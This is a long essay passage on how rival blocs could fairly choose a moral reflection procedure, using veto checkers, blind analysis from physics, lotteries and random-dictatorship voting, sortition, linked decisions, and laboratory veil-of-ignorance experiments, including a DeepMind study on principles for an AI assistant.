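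Yudkowsky's 2004 paper calls a conclusion distant if it would be hard to explain to the people whose wishes the AI is extrapolating. It suggests trusting distant conclusions more when they forbid something than when they demand it. If humanity's remote successors would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can follow, Yudkowsky would stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he would not fill people's lives with cheesecake. Under this rule, a slave-owning society would listen to a verdict against slavery more readily than to a call for some new and incomprehensible project. The rule would help less with reforms that require people to build something.

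### What one bit is worth

A simple example shows the value of checking a procedure before running it. A procedure has a 0.8 probability of being sound, in which case running it is worth 10, and a 0.2 probability of being broken, in which case running it is worth −100. Not running it is worth 0. The expected value of running it blind is therefore 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Parties free to choose would not run it, but parties who had bound themselves to it would have to accept the −12. If a checker could always tell the parties whether the procedure was sound, they would run it only if it was, which would raise the expected value to 0.8 × 10 = 8.

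Real checkers make mistakes. Let a be the chance that the checker rejects a sound procedure and b the chance that they approve a broken one. Following the checker is then worth 8(1 − a) − 20b.

| Rejects a sound procedure | Approves a broken procedure | Value of following the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 |
| 30% | 0% | 5.6 |
| 0% | 30% | 2 |
| 30% | 30% | −0.4 |

A wrong approval loses more value on average than a wrong rejection, so the blocs should prefer a strict checker. If the two error rates are equal, the check is useful only when they are below about 29%. Above that, the blocs would do better to ignore the checker and run nothing. Requiring approval from two independent checkers, each with a 10% rate of both kinds of error, raises the value from 5.2 to about 6.3.

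A biased checker can do more harm than a careless one. Suppose half of all sound procedures favour bloc A, and the checker belongs to A. If the checker rejects every broken procedure, but also every sound one that doesn't favour A, the value halves to 4, and two-thirds of the refusals block a sound procedure. If the checker instead looks only at whether A wins, and broken procedures favour A as often as sound ones do, the answer is unrelated to soundness and following it is worth −6.

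A checker who vetoes every verdict that shocks people can do great damage with few errors. Suppose a quarter of sound verdicts are shocking because they correct serious moral mistakes, and are worth 34 each. The rest mostly confirm what people already think and are worth 2 each, so the average is still 10. A checker who catches every broken procedure and also vetoes every shocking verdict wrongly rejects only a quarter of the sound verdicts, but the value falls from 8 to 1.2.

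Such a veto may still be reasonable each time. With these stakes, the blocs should run a procedure only if they are more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure that it is sound. After the shock that left them 73% sure, running it would have an expected value of −20. A careful society could therefore refuse one shocking verdict after another, while correctly believing each time that it was probably rejecting moral progress. To avoid this, it needs evidence that the procedure is sound other than its own reaction to the verdict.

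### Blind analysis in physics

In a blind analysis, physicists thoroughly test their method and settle every step before they look at the result. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example from the 1930s. Dunnington was measuring a property of the electron whose measured value depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to choose an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. The software for a later experiment, KTeV, added a secret random number to the result and could also reverse its sign. The team could then see that a correction changed the answer, but not whether it brought the answer closer to what they expected.

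Roodman argues that agreement with earlier measurements is no real evidence of whether a measurement was done correctly. Physicists should instead check that different parts of the data agree, that the result survives small changes of method, and that simulations match what they observe. This seems to contradict reflective equilibrium, but physicists make an exception for absurd results. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes an unwritten rule that nobody changes an analysis after seeing the answer, unless people would think it stupid not to. Its example is a dark matter search in which every candidate appears at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month.

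Stanford News (2015) reported that the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter wanted more scientists in other fields to adopt blind analysis. Large astronomical surveys already use elaborate versions of it. For *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026), researchers hid the results at three levels and removed each level only after the data had passed tests chosen in advance. They investigated a suspect group of galaxies before they knew the results, and later found that leaving the group out made no meaningful difference. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) reports about 2,000 consistency checks and lists the changes made to the original plan.

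Physicists seem to keep to these arrangements. According to *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025), comparable surveys changed little or nothing after seeing their results. But physicists' livelihoods and convictions rarely depend on the answer, and another team can repeat the measurement if they were wrong. Secrecy can also fail among people who want it. *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) reports that its main authors learned their results by accident near the end of the project. They had an outside coordinator and three draft versions of the results section ready, and they report that the leak influenced none of their choices.

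Golub thinks the method has little place in physics. He sees surprisingly little evidence that bias has distorted physicists' results, and he argues that hiding the answer makes unexpected errors and discoveries harder to find. KTeV had to reveal the sign early because the team could not assess some errors without it. Golub also retells the story of a team that searched for a rare particle decay, concentrated on removing background noise, and later found a signal it could have seen on the first day. A moral procedure could likewise have a fault that nobody thought to test for but that anyone would notice on seeing its verdict.

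### Checks that hide the winner

The blocs could borrow some of these methods. They might first test a procedure on moral questions that history has settled. For example, they could give it only what people knew in 1800 and ask it about slavery. *Constraining baryonic feedback and cosmology from DES Y3 and Planck PR4* (2025) similarly reproduced two published results before analysing its own combination of data.

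Suppose a sound procedure answers each historical question correctly 90% of the time and a broken one 50% of the time. One correct answer raises the probability of soundness from 80% to 88%, and a second independent one raises it to 93%, enough to justify running the procedure. But the members of an assembly already know which answer the examiners want, and an AI system trained on modern books may know it too. The tests also measure agreement with present opinion, so they cannot show whether a procedure would correct mistakes that everyone still makes. And if a fault affects only new questions, such as the rights of digital minds, a broken procedure is as likely to pass as a sound one.

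Designers could also tune a procedure until it passed. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that particle physicists who use part of their data to design an analysis must leave that part out of the final result to call the analysis fully blind. For the same reason, the blocs would need to keep some historical questions secret from the designers.

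Auditors could examine how a procedure reaches its conclusions without learning what they are. The team that combined the DES and Planck data looked at graphs with no numbers on the axes and checked whether different parts of the data agreed without learning the values they agreed on. Similarly, two assemblies could hear the same evidence, and an official could announce only whether they had reached the same verdict. Disagreement would show that the result depended heavily on who happened to attend. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both assemblies might share a prejudice or have heard the same misleading witness.

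Arguments are harder to disguise than numbers. An auditor could check the facts, count each side's speaking time and read transcripts with the blocs' names removed, but someone who reads a long argument about the moral status of embryos can usually guess its conclusion. Someone must also keep the answer secret. *Flexible Yet Fair*, which recommends blind analysis to psychologists, requires at least two people, one to hide the data and another to design the analysis. The blocs would have to find someone they all trusted to keep the answer, and stop anyone with a capable AI system from privately forecasting it.

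A one-bit veto, like the one Yudkowsky's Last Judge holds, reveals less than an audit but depends more on one person's judgement. The blocs could limit the checker's power by showing them only the results of the historical tests and audits. The checker could then not favour a bloc based on who wins, but would also miss an obviously monstrous verdict. As a compromise, a second checker could see the verdict but reject it only on grounds the blocs had listed beforehand, such as mass killing.

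### Safeguards for early promises

If the blocs cannot test a procedure well enough before committing to it, they can still limit the damage if it turns out to be a mistake. Forethought's essay on early agreements distinguishes two reasons for regret: someone may lose a fair bet, or grow wiser and see that the bet was foolish from the start. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

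Forethought suggests that only people who show that they really understand a deal should be able to make it, ideally after passing a test that also assesses wisdom and good judgement. It concedes that people disagree about how strict such a requirement should be even for organ donation and elective surgery. A signatory to a reflection procedure could show that they understood its rules and the range of possible verdicts, but not the verdict it would reach. The test would also need to be protected from the blocs, because if more of B's members than A's failed it, B would lose influence before reflection began.

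Another safeguard is a clause that lets an agreed future AI model void the deal if it decides that a signatory seriously misjudged the terms, given what they could have known at the time. Courts release people from some contracts made under duress or by mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought would allow broader grounds, and it leaves open who would decide and by what standard. Because a losing bloc could use the clause to escape the deal, the blocs would have to choose and test the model in advance, as Ava and Ben would with their arbiter. Even a fair ruling would come too late if the verdict had already had irreversible effects.

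Forethought thinks a limit on stakes may be more robust, such as letting nobody commit more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. It also suggests restricting what the winners may do with the resources, for instance by forbidding weapons. If the procedure worth −12 were run blind, a 10% limit would reduce the average loss from 12 to 1.2 and the worst loss from 100 to 10, provided the harm stayed within that tenth of the future.

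The limited run could also serve as a trial. If the blocs learned from it for certain whether the procedure was sound, they could apply a sound one to the remaining nine-tenths and abandon a broken one. The plan would then be worth −1.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 6, not far below the 8 from a perfect check. But the blocs would also learn which of them the procedure tends to favour, so they would have to agree beforehand on what result would count as a failure.

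## Theory: drawing lots, and deciding many questions under one rule

Any agreement that depends on the blocs not knowing which procedure favours them can collapse once they see a forecast. A lottery doesn't depend on that ignorance. Suppose A, B and C agree to roll a die and adopt X on a 1 or 2, Y on a 3 or 4, and Z on a 5 or 6. Each bloc can study every rating and still not know which procedure it will get. Better forecasts of moral reflection don't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the die.

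| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure X | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Procedure Y | 2 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Procedure Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Equal lottery | 5.33 | 5 | 2.67 | 13 |

Each bloc can expect the average of its three ratings from the lottery, as it could from a blind pick under outcome ignorance. A slightly prefers the lottery to Z, B has no preference, and C would lose 2.33 points by accepting it, so whether a bloc favors the lottery still depends on which bloc it is. Someone under seat ignorance would expect 4.33 from the lottery and 5 from Z, and would choose Z. An impartial person would therefore not choose an equal lottery, even though it gives fair chances.

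If A were a little cautious, even A would no longer prefer the lottery, just as caution removed the preference for the gamble between X and Y. With square-root utility, the lottery is worth as much to A as a guaranteed 4.9, and less than that to B and C, so all three would prefer Z.

### Keeping reasons out

The political theorist Peter Stone argues that a lottery is useful because it keeps bad reasons from affecting a decision, which he calls its sanitizing effect. A lottery also keeps out good reasons, which is why *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), a blog post about Stone's book of the same name, describes lotteries as "arational." According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone recommends lotteries only where the bad reasons they exclude outweigh the good ones.

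The blocs' bad reason for backing a procedure is that it favours their own side. Rolling a die keeps that reason from affecting the choice, however high-minded the argument for the procedure. But it also excludes good reasons, such as the fact that Z gives nobody less than 5, or any evidence that a procedure is broken. The blocs would do better to reject broken procedures first and draw lots among the rest, although a bloc could then present a partisan objection as a technical one.

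The review separates two aims that Stone treats as one, preventing partiality and giving everyone an equal chance. It cites the philosopher Matt Cavanagh, who thinks lotteries are just only because they prevent partiality. An outsider with no stake in the result who picked Z would show no partiality, even though X and Y had no chance.

Lotteries give losers a better explanation than secrecy does. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, distinguishes objective chance from ignorance. Before a fair coin toss, no evidence anyone could obtain would settle the result. Once the coin has landed under a cup, the result is fixed but unseen. In one of his examples, an official decides between two 50-year-olds by looking up the lottery numbers that once assigned them to universities. Everyone has forgotten the numbers, so the odds seem even. But with a lower number the loser would have studied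 in another city, made other friends and become a rather different person, so it means little to tell him that he could easily have won.

Withholding forecasts keeps the blocs from knowing an outcome that is already fixed. If a computed extrapolation would always have rejected bloc A's values, A could have won only by being a different bloc. But if a die roll picks Y, anyone can truthfully tell A that a slightly different roll would have picked X.

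This may not console A much. The philosopher John Broome holds that some unfairness remains when two patients have equal claims to a kidney and only one gets it. He also suggested that a chance of winning is something of value that the lottery distributes. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rejects this, as Stone does. If chances could make up for losing, the losers should get larger chances than the winner, and no lottery can arrange that.

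Philosophers usually reserve lotteries for indivisible goods. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss donors who are unsure which moral theory is right and split their money among the charities that different theories recommend. If the blocs could apply each procedure to a third of the future, and rated the whole by its average, they would get the lottery's averages without the risk. They could not divide a verdict that has to apply everywhere.

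### Drawing one ballot

The blocs could also vote and let chance choose a ballot. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) describes a scheme in which voters put ranked ballots in a hat, someone draws one, and the group adopts whatever that ballot ranks first. This scheme, now called random dictatorship, is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can do better by misreporting their preferences, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and its first choice then wins. If A put Z first instead of X, A's expected rating of the outcome would fall from 5.33 to 4.

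This property is especially useful when forecasts are good, because even a bloc that could predict every verdict and every other vote would have no reason to lie on its ballot.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof voting scheme that uses ranked ballots without ties is a random mixture of two sorts of rule. One gives a single voter all the influence, and the other limits the result to a fixed pair of options. For example, a group can draw two options from a hat and take a majority vote between them. Among the three blocs, X would beat Y, and Z would beat either of them, so Z would win two times in three and X one time in three. The ratings would average 6.33 for A, 3.67 for B and 4 for C. The total of 14 is higher than random dictatorship's 13, but the group could also draw two options that everyone dislikes. Gibbard credits the economist Hugo Sonnenschein with showing that only mixtures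 of dictatorships remain if there are at least three options and the scheme must never adopt one that everybody ranks below another.

Gibbard called his examples "unattractive" and showed that a guaranteed compromise can be better for everyone than a draw. Suppose Z gave A and B 6 each instead of 5. Drawing a ballot would then be worth 5.67 to A, 5.33 to B and 2.67 to C, so every bloc would prefer Z for certain, but the draw still gives Z only one chance in three. A strategy-proof scheme that always avoided such losses would have to make one voter a permanent dictator.

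### Bargaining before the draw

The blocs might recover the compromise by negotiating before they vote. This idea comes from work on moral uncertainty, which concerns how a person should act when they don't know which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote as if each option's chance of adoption equalled its share of the votes.

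Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop this into proportional-chances voting. Before a vote, delegates may trade votes, introduce new options or agree to support a compromise. Since every vote changes the odds, a party with 90% of the seats still gains by winning over the other 10%. *Resolving moral uncertainty with randomization* proposes following each theory with a probability equal to one's confidence in it, a simpler rule that requires no negotiation.

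In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% of her confidence to a theory that favours pork pie, 30% to one that favours linguine with clams, 20% to one that forbids only pork, and 10% to one that is concerned with all animals and favours lentil curry. Few delegates would put the curry first, but none would strongly object to it, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on it.

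Each bloc can gain by breaking the deal. In the version where Z gives A and B 6 each, the blocs are certain to get Z if both keep a promise to vote for it. But if B keeps the promise and A secretly votes for X, A expects 7 and B only 4.33. B has the same incentive to break the promise. An individual voter always does best by voting for their favourite, which makes the draw strategy-proof but also makes the promise unreliable. The blocs would need open ballots or some other means of enforcement.

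Bargaining may also exclude someone. Suppose a fourth procedure, W, gives A and B 8 each and C only 1. If A and B both vote for it, they can expect 7 each, and C's expected rating falls from 2.67 to 2.33. C is still better off than under majority rule, which would pick W over Z and leave C with 1.

Newberry and Ord do not want Kira to end up with a dinner that almost no delegate supports, so they adopt Bostrom's further suggestion that the delegates believe in the lottery while the option with the most votes actually wins. The forum post *Polymath style attack on the parliamentary model for moral uncertainty* quotes a comment that deciding what the delegates should know creates a dilemma. Newberry and Ord admit that real members of parliament would notice the deception. A bloc with 60% of the votes would then have no reason to bargain, so real blocs would have to hold the lottery and accept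 its result.

### Who fills the hat

Somebody has to decide which faces of the die stand for which procedure. Jon Elster, in a lecture published by Tanner Lectures (2024), points out that another lottery cannot settle this in general, because it would need its own assignment. At some point a person must pick. This does no harm if the die is fair and nobody can predict the roll. Alternatively, each bloc could seal a number from 0 to 2 in an envelope. The blocs would then open the envelopes together, add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 3. Each remainder is equally likely if at least one bloc chose its number at random and kept it secret.

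The weights are more contentious. Suppose A has 50% of the population, B 30% and C 20%, and the lottery weights match these shares. A then expects 6.1 points, B 4.2 and C 2.3. Moving one percentage point of probability from Y to X would raise A's expectation by 0.07 points and lower B's by 0.08. With reliable forecasts, each bloc can calculate what any proposed set of weights is worth to it, so the blocs can fight over weights as they did over procedures. Philosophers disagree about the weights too. Spiekermann reports that Broome would give people chances in proportion to the strength of their claims, while others would hold lotteries only between people whose claims are exactly equal.

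If the blocs draw among procedures, A can also add a second citizens' assembly with a different timetable and the same forecast verdict. Two of the four options then favour A, so A expects 6.25, B expects 4 and C expects 2.5. B can respond by adding a second long reflection, and so on. Drawing among ballots instead removes the advantage, because extra assemblies only split A's own votes. Newberry and Ord's delegates avoid a similar problem by voting as individuals, so it doesn't matter whether a theory is counted once or as ten slightly different versions.

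Near-duplicate options cause a further difficulty, because A may not care which of two timetables the assembly follows while C cares a great deal. A's ballot would then contain a tie, and Gibbard's main theorem does not cover ballots with ties. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to such ballots is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker definition of strategy-proofness. The blocs must therefore tolerate some avoidable losses or some dishonest voting.

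### A disastrous draw, or a second one

A real lottery could also pick a catastrophe. If 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, as in Cederborg's example, random dictatorship gives them a 1% chance of doing so. The blocs could prevent this by ignoring any procedure with less than 5% of the ballots. But people whose harmless favourite had 4% would then do better to vote for their second choice, so people would no longer reliably vote honestly. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved a general result of this kind. A mechanism that limits the role of chance and meets a unanimity condition is either open to manipulation or dictatorial.

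Vetoes are another safeguard. If each bloc may strike out the procedure it rates lowest, A and C strike out Y, B strikes out X, and only Z remains. But with many parties, some of them fanatical, vetoes could eliminate every procedure.

Losers may also want to roll again. If the die lands on X, B gets 1 but would expect 5 from a new roll, and C gets 2 but would expect 2.67. If it lands on Y, A and C want another roll. If a majority can demand a new roll, the blocs will keep rolling until the die lands on Z, when only A would want to continue. This produces the same result as a majority vote, but more slowly, and A might have refused a majority vote at the start.

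The blocs could agree beforehand on a single roll. Spiekermann's explanation supports this, because the loser had the same chance of winning the first roll as it would have in a second, and a new roll would only give somebody else the same complaint. But B still gains 4 points if it can get the result cancelled. A lottery keeps the blocs from knowing the winner until they have agreed, but after the roll they are as tempted to break the agreement as they would be after a forecast.

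### How much uncertainty a random panel restores

Sortition draws people instead of procedures. How much uncertainty it restores depends mainly on the size of the panel. Suppose 60% of a large population favours procedure X over Y, and the panel votes without changing anyone's mind. If k is the number of panel members who favour X, the chance that they form a majority of an n-member panel is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

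C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

| Panel size | Chance of a majority for X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

If 60% of the population favours X, a panel of one (a random dictatorship) gives the minority a 40% chance of deciding. With a panel of 100, an opinion poll is enough to forecast the verdict. The verdict is harder to predict when the population is closely divided. If only 51% favours X, a panel of 101 has a majority for it about 58% of the time. Requiring a two-thirds majority would not restore much uncertainty in the 60% case. A panel of 100 would reach that threshold for X only about 9% of the time, so everyone could predict that the default would probably stand.

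Making a panel more representative also makes its result more predictable. Suppose half the population is over 50, and X is favoured by 90% of the older half and 30% of the younger half, or 60% overall. If organisers draw 100 people at random from the whole population, the chance that X lacks a majority is about 3%. If they draw exactly 50 from each age group, it falls to under 1%. If they set quotas by opinion, the result is certain.

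However, a larger panel is more likely to choose the compromise, Z. Suppose the three blocs are equally large and panels compare the procedures in pairs. A panel of one picks Z a third of the time. In a panel of three, Z wins if the members come from three different blocs or if at least two come from C, so its chance rises to 13/27, or about 48%. In a very large panel, no bloc is likely to have a majority, so Z almost always wins. Bloc A can foresee this and has a slight motive to oppose large panels, because its expected rating falls from 5.33 with a panel of one to about 5 with a very large one. Bloc B expects 5 from a panel of any size, and bloc C gains from a larger one.

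Deliberation could restore some uncertainty if nobody can predict its effect. Suppose an argument is equally likely to leave support for X at 60% or to reduce it to 45% throughout the population. The chance that a panel of 100 has a majority for X then falls from 97% to about 55%. A good forecast of the argument's effect would remove this uncertainty, but a larger panel would not, because the argument moves everyone in the same direction.

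The blocs would have to agree, before anyone draws the panel members' names, to accept the panel's choice. Once organisers publish the names, an AI system can try to forecast how those people will vote.

### Spreading the risk

Bundling decisions leaves each one as contentious as before but makes it a smaller part of what a party stands to win or lose. Suppose an even-handed rule will settle many questions, and on each one B has an equal chance of getting 9 or 1. B then expects 5 per question, with a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 4 and a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 16. If the questions are independent, the variance of B's total over n questions is 16n. The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is 16n/n², or 16/n, and its standard deviation is 4/√n.

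| Equally important questions | Spread of B's average | Chance that B averages less than 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 31% |
| 16 | 1 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.6% |

B can accept a rule that may hurt it on any particular question because a very bad average result across many questions is unlikely. This strengthens the case for general and lasting constitutional rules, but only if they are even-handed. If a rule gives A a 55% chance of winning each question, A has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 questions and a more than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Adding questions therefore makes it easier to tell who gains from a biased rule. Large panels are predictable for the same reason.

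Bundling also doesn't help a party with a low average. If the blocs rolled the die separately for each of 100 questions, and the ratings in the table applied to every question, C would almost certainly average close to 2.67.

### Linking decisions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows that bundling decisions can also discourage people from exaggerating how much they care. In its example, two people must choose between options a and b. Each prefers one option with a strength of 1 or 2, and all four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. If they disagree, the person with the stronger preference should win. But if the outcome depends on how much they say they care, both will say 2. For a single decision, the best rule that gives neither person a reason to lie is to vote and toss a coin if they disagree, which ignores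 the strength of their preferences.

Now suppose they face K such decisions. The mechanism requires each person to claim a strong preference for a on exactly a quarter of the decisions, a weak one for a on another quarter, and likewise for b. An official then makes each decision as if every claim were true. Someone who uses a strong claim on a decision they hardly care about has one fewer for a decision that matters to them.

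Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as K grows, each person's average result approaches what they would get if everyone told the truth. The target rule must be efficient, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering another's. People may have to lie on a few questions because their real preferences don't exactly match the budget, but the share of such questions shrinks at a rate of about 1/√K. The mechanism doesn't need money or comparisons between people's utilities, and a coalition's possible gains from manipulating it also disappear as K grows. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness and finds that the theorem still holds with a looser one.

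The mechanism needs each bloc to be unsure what the others will announce on particular questions. It does not need complete outcome ignorance, because a bloc can know its own preferences on every question and still have a reason to be truthful. Suppose A and B face two questions, and each must make a strong claim on one and a weak claim on the other. A wins a question if B agrees with it or if A's claim is stronger, and a coin flip decides between equal claims. Winning the first question is worth 2 to A, and winning the second is worth 1. If A learns that B agrees with it on the first and will make a weak claim against it on the second, honesty gives A an expected 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If A instead makes its strong claim on the second question, it wins both and gets 3. So if A can accurately forecast B's announcements, it can gain from the lying that the budget of claims was meant to prevent.

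Participants must also accept or refuse the whole bundle. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that if people could withdraw from individual decisions, some could choose which decisions to lie about and then which to opt out of. Whether participants accept the bundle depends partly on what happens if they refuse. A seller who happens to value all 500 objects in a bundle highly may do better to keep them. A bloc with unusually demanding convictions could likewise prefer no agreement, although this becomes less likely as the number of independent questions grows.

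### When a bundle behaves like a single decision

The averaging depends on independence. If any two of B's results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of its average over n questions is

(16/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This never falls below 16ρ, however large n becomes. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.25, the spread is about 2, no better than with four independent questions. Moral questions could easily be this correlated, since a panel that trusts religious authority on one question will probably trust it on others.

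One very important question can have the same effect. If it carries half the weight and 99 others share the rest, the spread is again about 2. If it carries 90% of the weight, the spread is 3.6, hardly less than for a single decision. Impatience also limits the averaging. Jackson and Sonnenschein point out that when people make linked decisions over time, their discount rate determines how many decisions effectively count. If B values each year's question at 90% of the one before, an endless series averages out risk only as well as 19 equally important questions.

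A forecast of the whole bundle removes the remaining uncertainty. If B learns that its average over 100 questions will be 4.6, it has a reason to reject the rule before signing. That reason is weaker than if B were deciding a single question on its own and foresaw losing it, because B would fall only 0.4 below the expected average instead of 4. A forecast of just one of the 100 questions would change B's expected average by at most 0.04.

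Choosing a reflection procedure settles many moral questions at once, but the verdicts may not balance out between the blocs as a large bundle of independent decisions would. If X's verdicts on 100 equally important questions were independent, and each was equally likely to favour A or B, both blocs would rate X close to 5. Ratings of 9 and 1 suggest that its verdicts tend to favour the same bloc or that one verdict outweighs the rest. Both are plausible, because a procedure that gives great weight to first intuitions will do so on every question, and a verdict on whose interests count will affect most of the later ones. If the result is also irreversible, the choice of procedure will outweigh the other decisions, and adding taxes or trade to the agreement will barely reduce the spread.

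The blocs could instead divide the choice, using different procedures and different people for separate questions and postponing anything irreversible. Newberry and Ord point out that delegates who settle questions one at a time can miss a combination that everyone would prefer, because they cannot give way on one question in return for another. Negotiating every decision at once solves that problem, but it gives the delegates more than they could work through in practice.

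## Experiments: how people choose behind a veil, and whether they comply afterwards

Laboratory researchers have placed people behind veils of ignorance since the 1980s. Some ask participants to imagine not knowing who they are in a dilemma. Others hide each participant's position until after the choice, then pay participants according to that position. In a smaller number of experiments, people agree on a rule, learn their roles, and may then break the rule without penalty. Someone who reasons fairly about an imaginary case may still act selfishly when the money is real. Marcon and Faillo (2020), in *Distributive Justice in the Lab*, treat private reflection behind a veil and actual agreement as separate possible reasons for keeping a fair rule.

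### Imagining a veil

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested an imagined veil of ignorance in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first asked themselves what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then answered the ordinary version of the same dilemma. They chose the greater good more often than those who skipped the first step. This held for a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical one, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real donation.

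Karen Huang described the donation experiment in an interview for Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020). Participants decided whether $200 should go to a charity that treats blindness in the United States or to one that does so in India. Those in the veil group first imagined having a one in three chance of being an American who would benefit and a two in three chance of being an Indian who would. They were more likely than other participants to give the money to the Indian charity.

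In the self-driving car dilemma, a car can save either its one passenger or nine pedestrians, and the participant imagines a one in ten chance of being the passenger. Someone who cared only about surviving would also want the car to save the nine, since that gives them a 90% chance of living instead of 10%. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, criticised the experiment because they thought such uneven odds invite selfish reasoning, according to Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*.

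Selfish choices behind the veil would not have troubled Harsanyi, because his argument relies on selfish choosers. The participants also gave their final answers to the ordinary dilemma, where the veil's odds no longer applied. Huang, Greene and Bazerman report that neither practice with probabilities nor simply taking other people's perspective can explain the effect. Bruno and colleagues add that support for saving the greater number still rose in a later experiment that gave people even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian.

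Bruno and colleagues ran their own version with 239 Italian participants, who learned more about their role in the accident from one scenario to the next. Support for saving the greater number fell once participants were personally involved. The effect of the veil also seemed to depend on the order in which participants received the information. Whoever runs such an exercise for the three blocs could therefore influence the result by deciding what to reveal first.

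The imagined veil can also change the minds of people who have something to lose. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked two samples, of 414 and 1,276 people, who should get a scarce ventilator during the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants normally opposed giving priority to younger patients, but they supported it when asked which policy they would prefer if they did not know whether they were young or old. The choices were hypothetical, and the experiment did not test whether older people would accept the policy in a hospital.

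### Choosing with a hidden position

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report 98 experiments in which groups of five students were asked to choose a principle for distributing income before they knew which income each of them would get. The experiments took place in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. In the basic version, each group discussed four principles, usually for about 25 minutes: raising the lowest income as far as possible (Rawls's difference principle), maximising the average income, maximising the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and maximising the average while limiting the gap between the richest and poorest. The experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted the group's principle and assigned each member an income from it at random. If the group could not agree unanimously, the experimenters picked any distribution at random.

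Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 chose the guaranteed minimum, ten the highest average, seven the limited gap and only one the difference principle. Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, only seven failed to reach it, all of them in Warsaw, where the organisers had mistakenly made people vote after five minutes.

Participants worried about both hunger and incentives. One wanted to be rich, "but I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry". The average minimum was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American sites, and about $19,700 in Warsaw. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey had already reported the same preference in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), where they called the principle "intuitionistic", Rawls's term for a principle that balances several values.

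People who reason like these students would disagree sometimes with Harsanyi and sometimes with Rawls about the blocs' procedures. If they insisted that every bloc get at least 4, they would reject procedure W, which gives A and B 8 each but C only 1, and choose Z, as Rawls would. If W gave C 4 instead, they would choose W, because its average would be 6.7 against 5 for Z. The blocs would still have to agree on the minimum, and the groups in Warsaw and North America set very different minimums.

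Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the size of the possible gains and losses, and in some experiments removed all mention of justice. But they did not run groups whose members knew their incomes in advance, so their results show what people choose behind a veil but not how much the veil changes their choice. An experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *All's fair*, makes this comparison. Her participants chose more equal distributions behind the veil than without it, though only a minority followed maximin. Many wanted equality for its own sake as well as for insurance.

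### Principles for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, compared people with and without a veil on a larger scale. They recruited 2,508 people online for a game about harvesting trees. Each participant had one of four fields, some with many more trees than others, and earned a bonus for every tree harvested there. Participants also chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when it harvested trees. It could help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping players who already had good fields. Unlike the control group, the veil group chose without knowing which field they had.

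The table gives odds ratios, which are the veil group's odds of making a choice divided by the control group's. The odds are the number of people who make the choice divided by the number who don't. For example, if half the control group helped the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of the veil group did.

| Study | Recruited | Version | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for repeating the choice |
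|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Basic game, larger sample | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 | No clear difference |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

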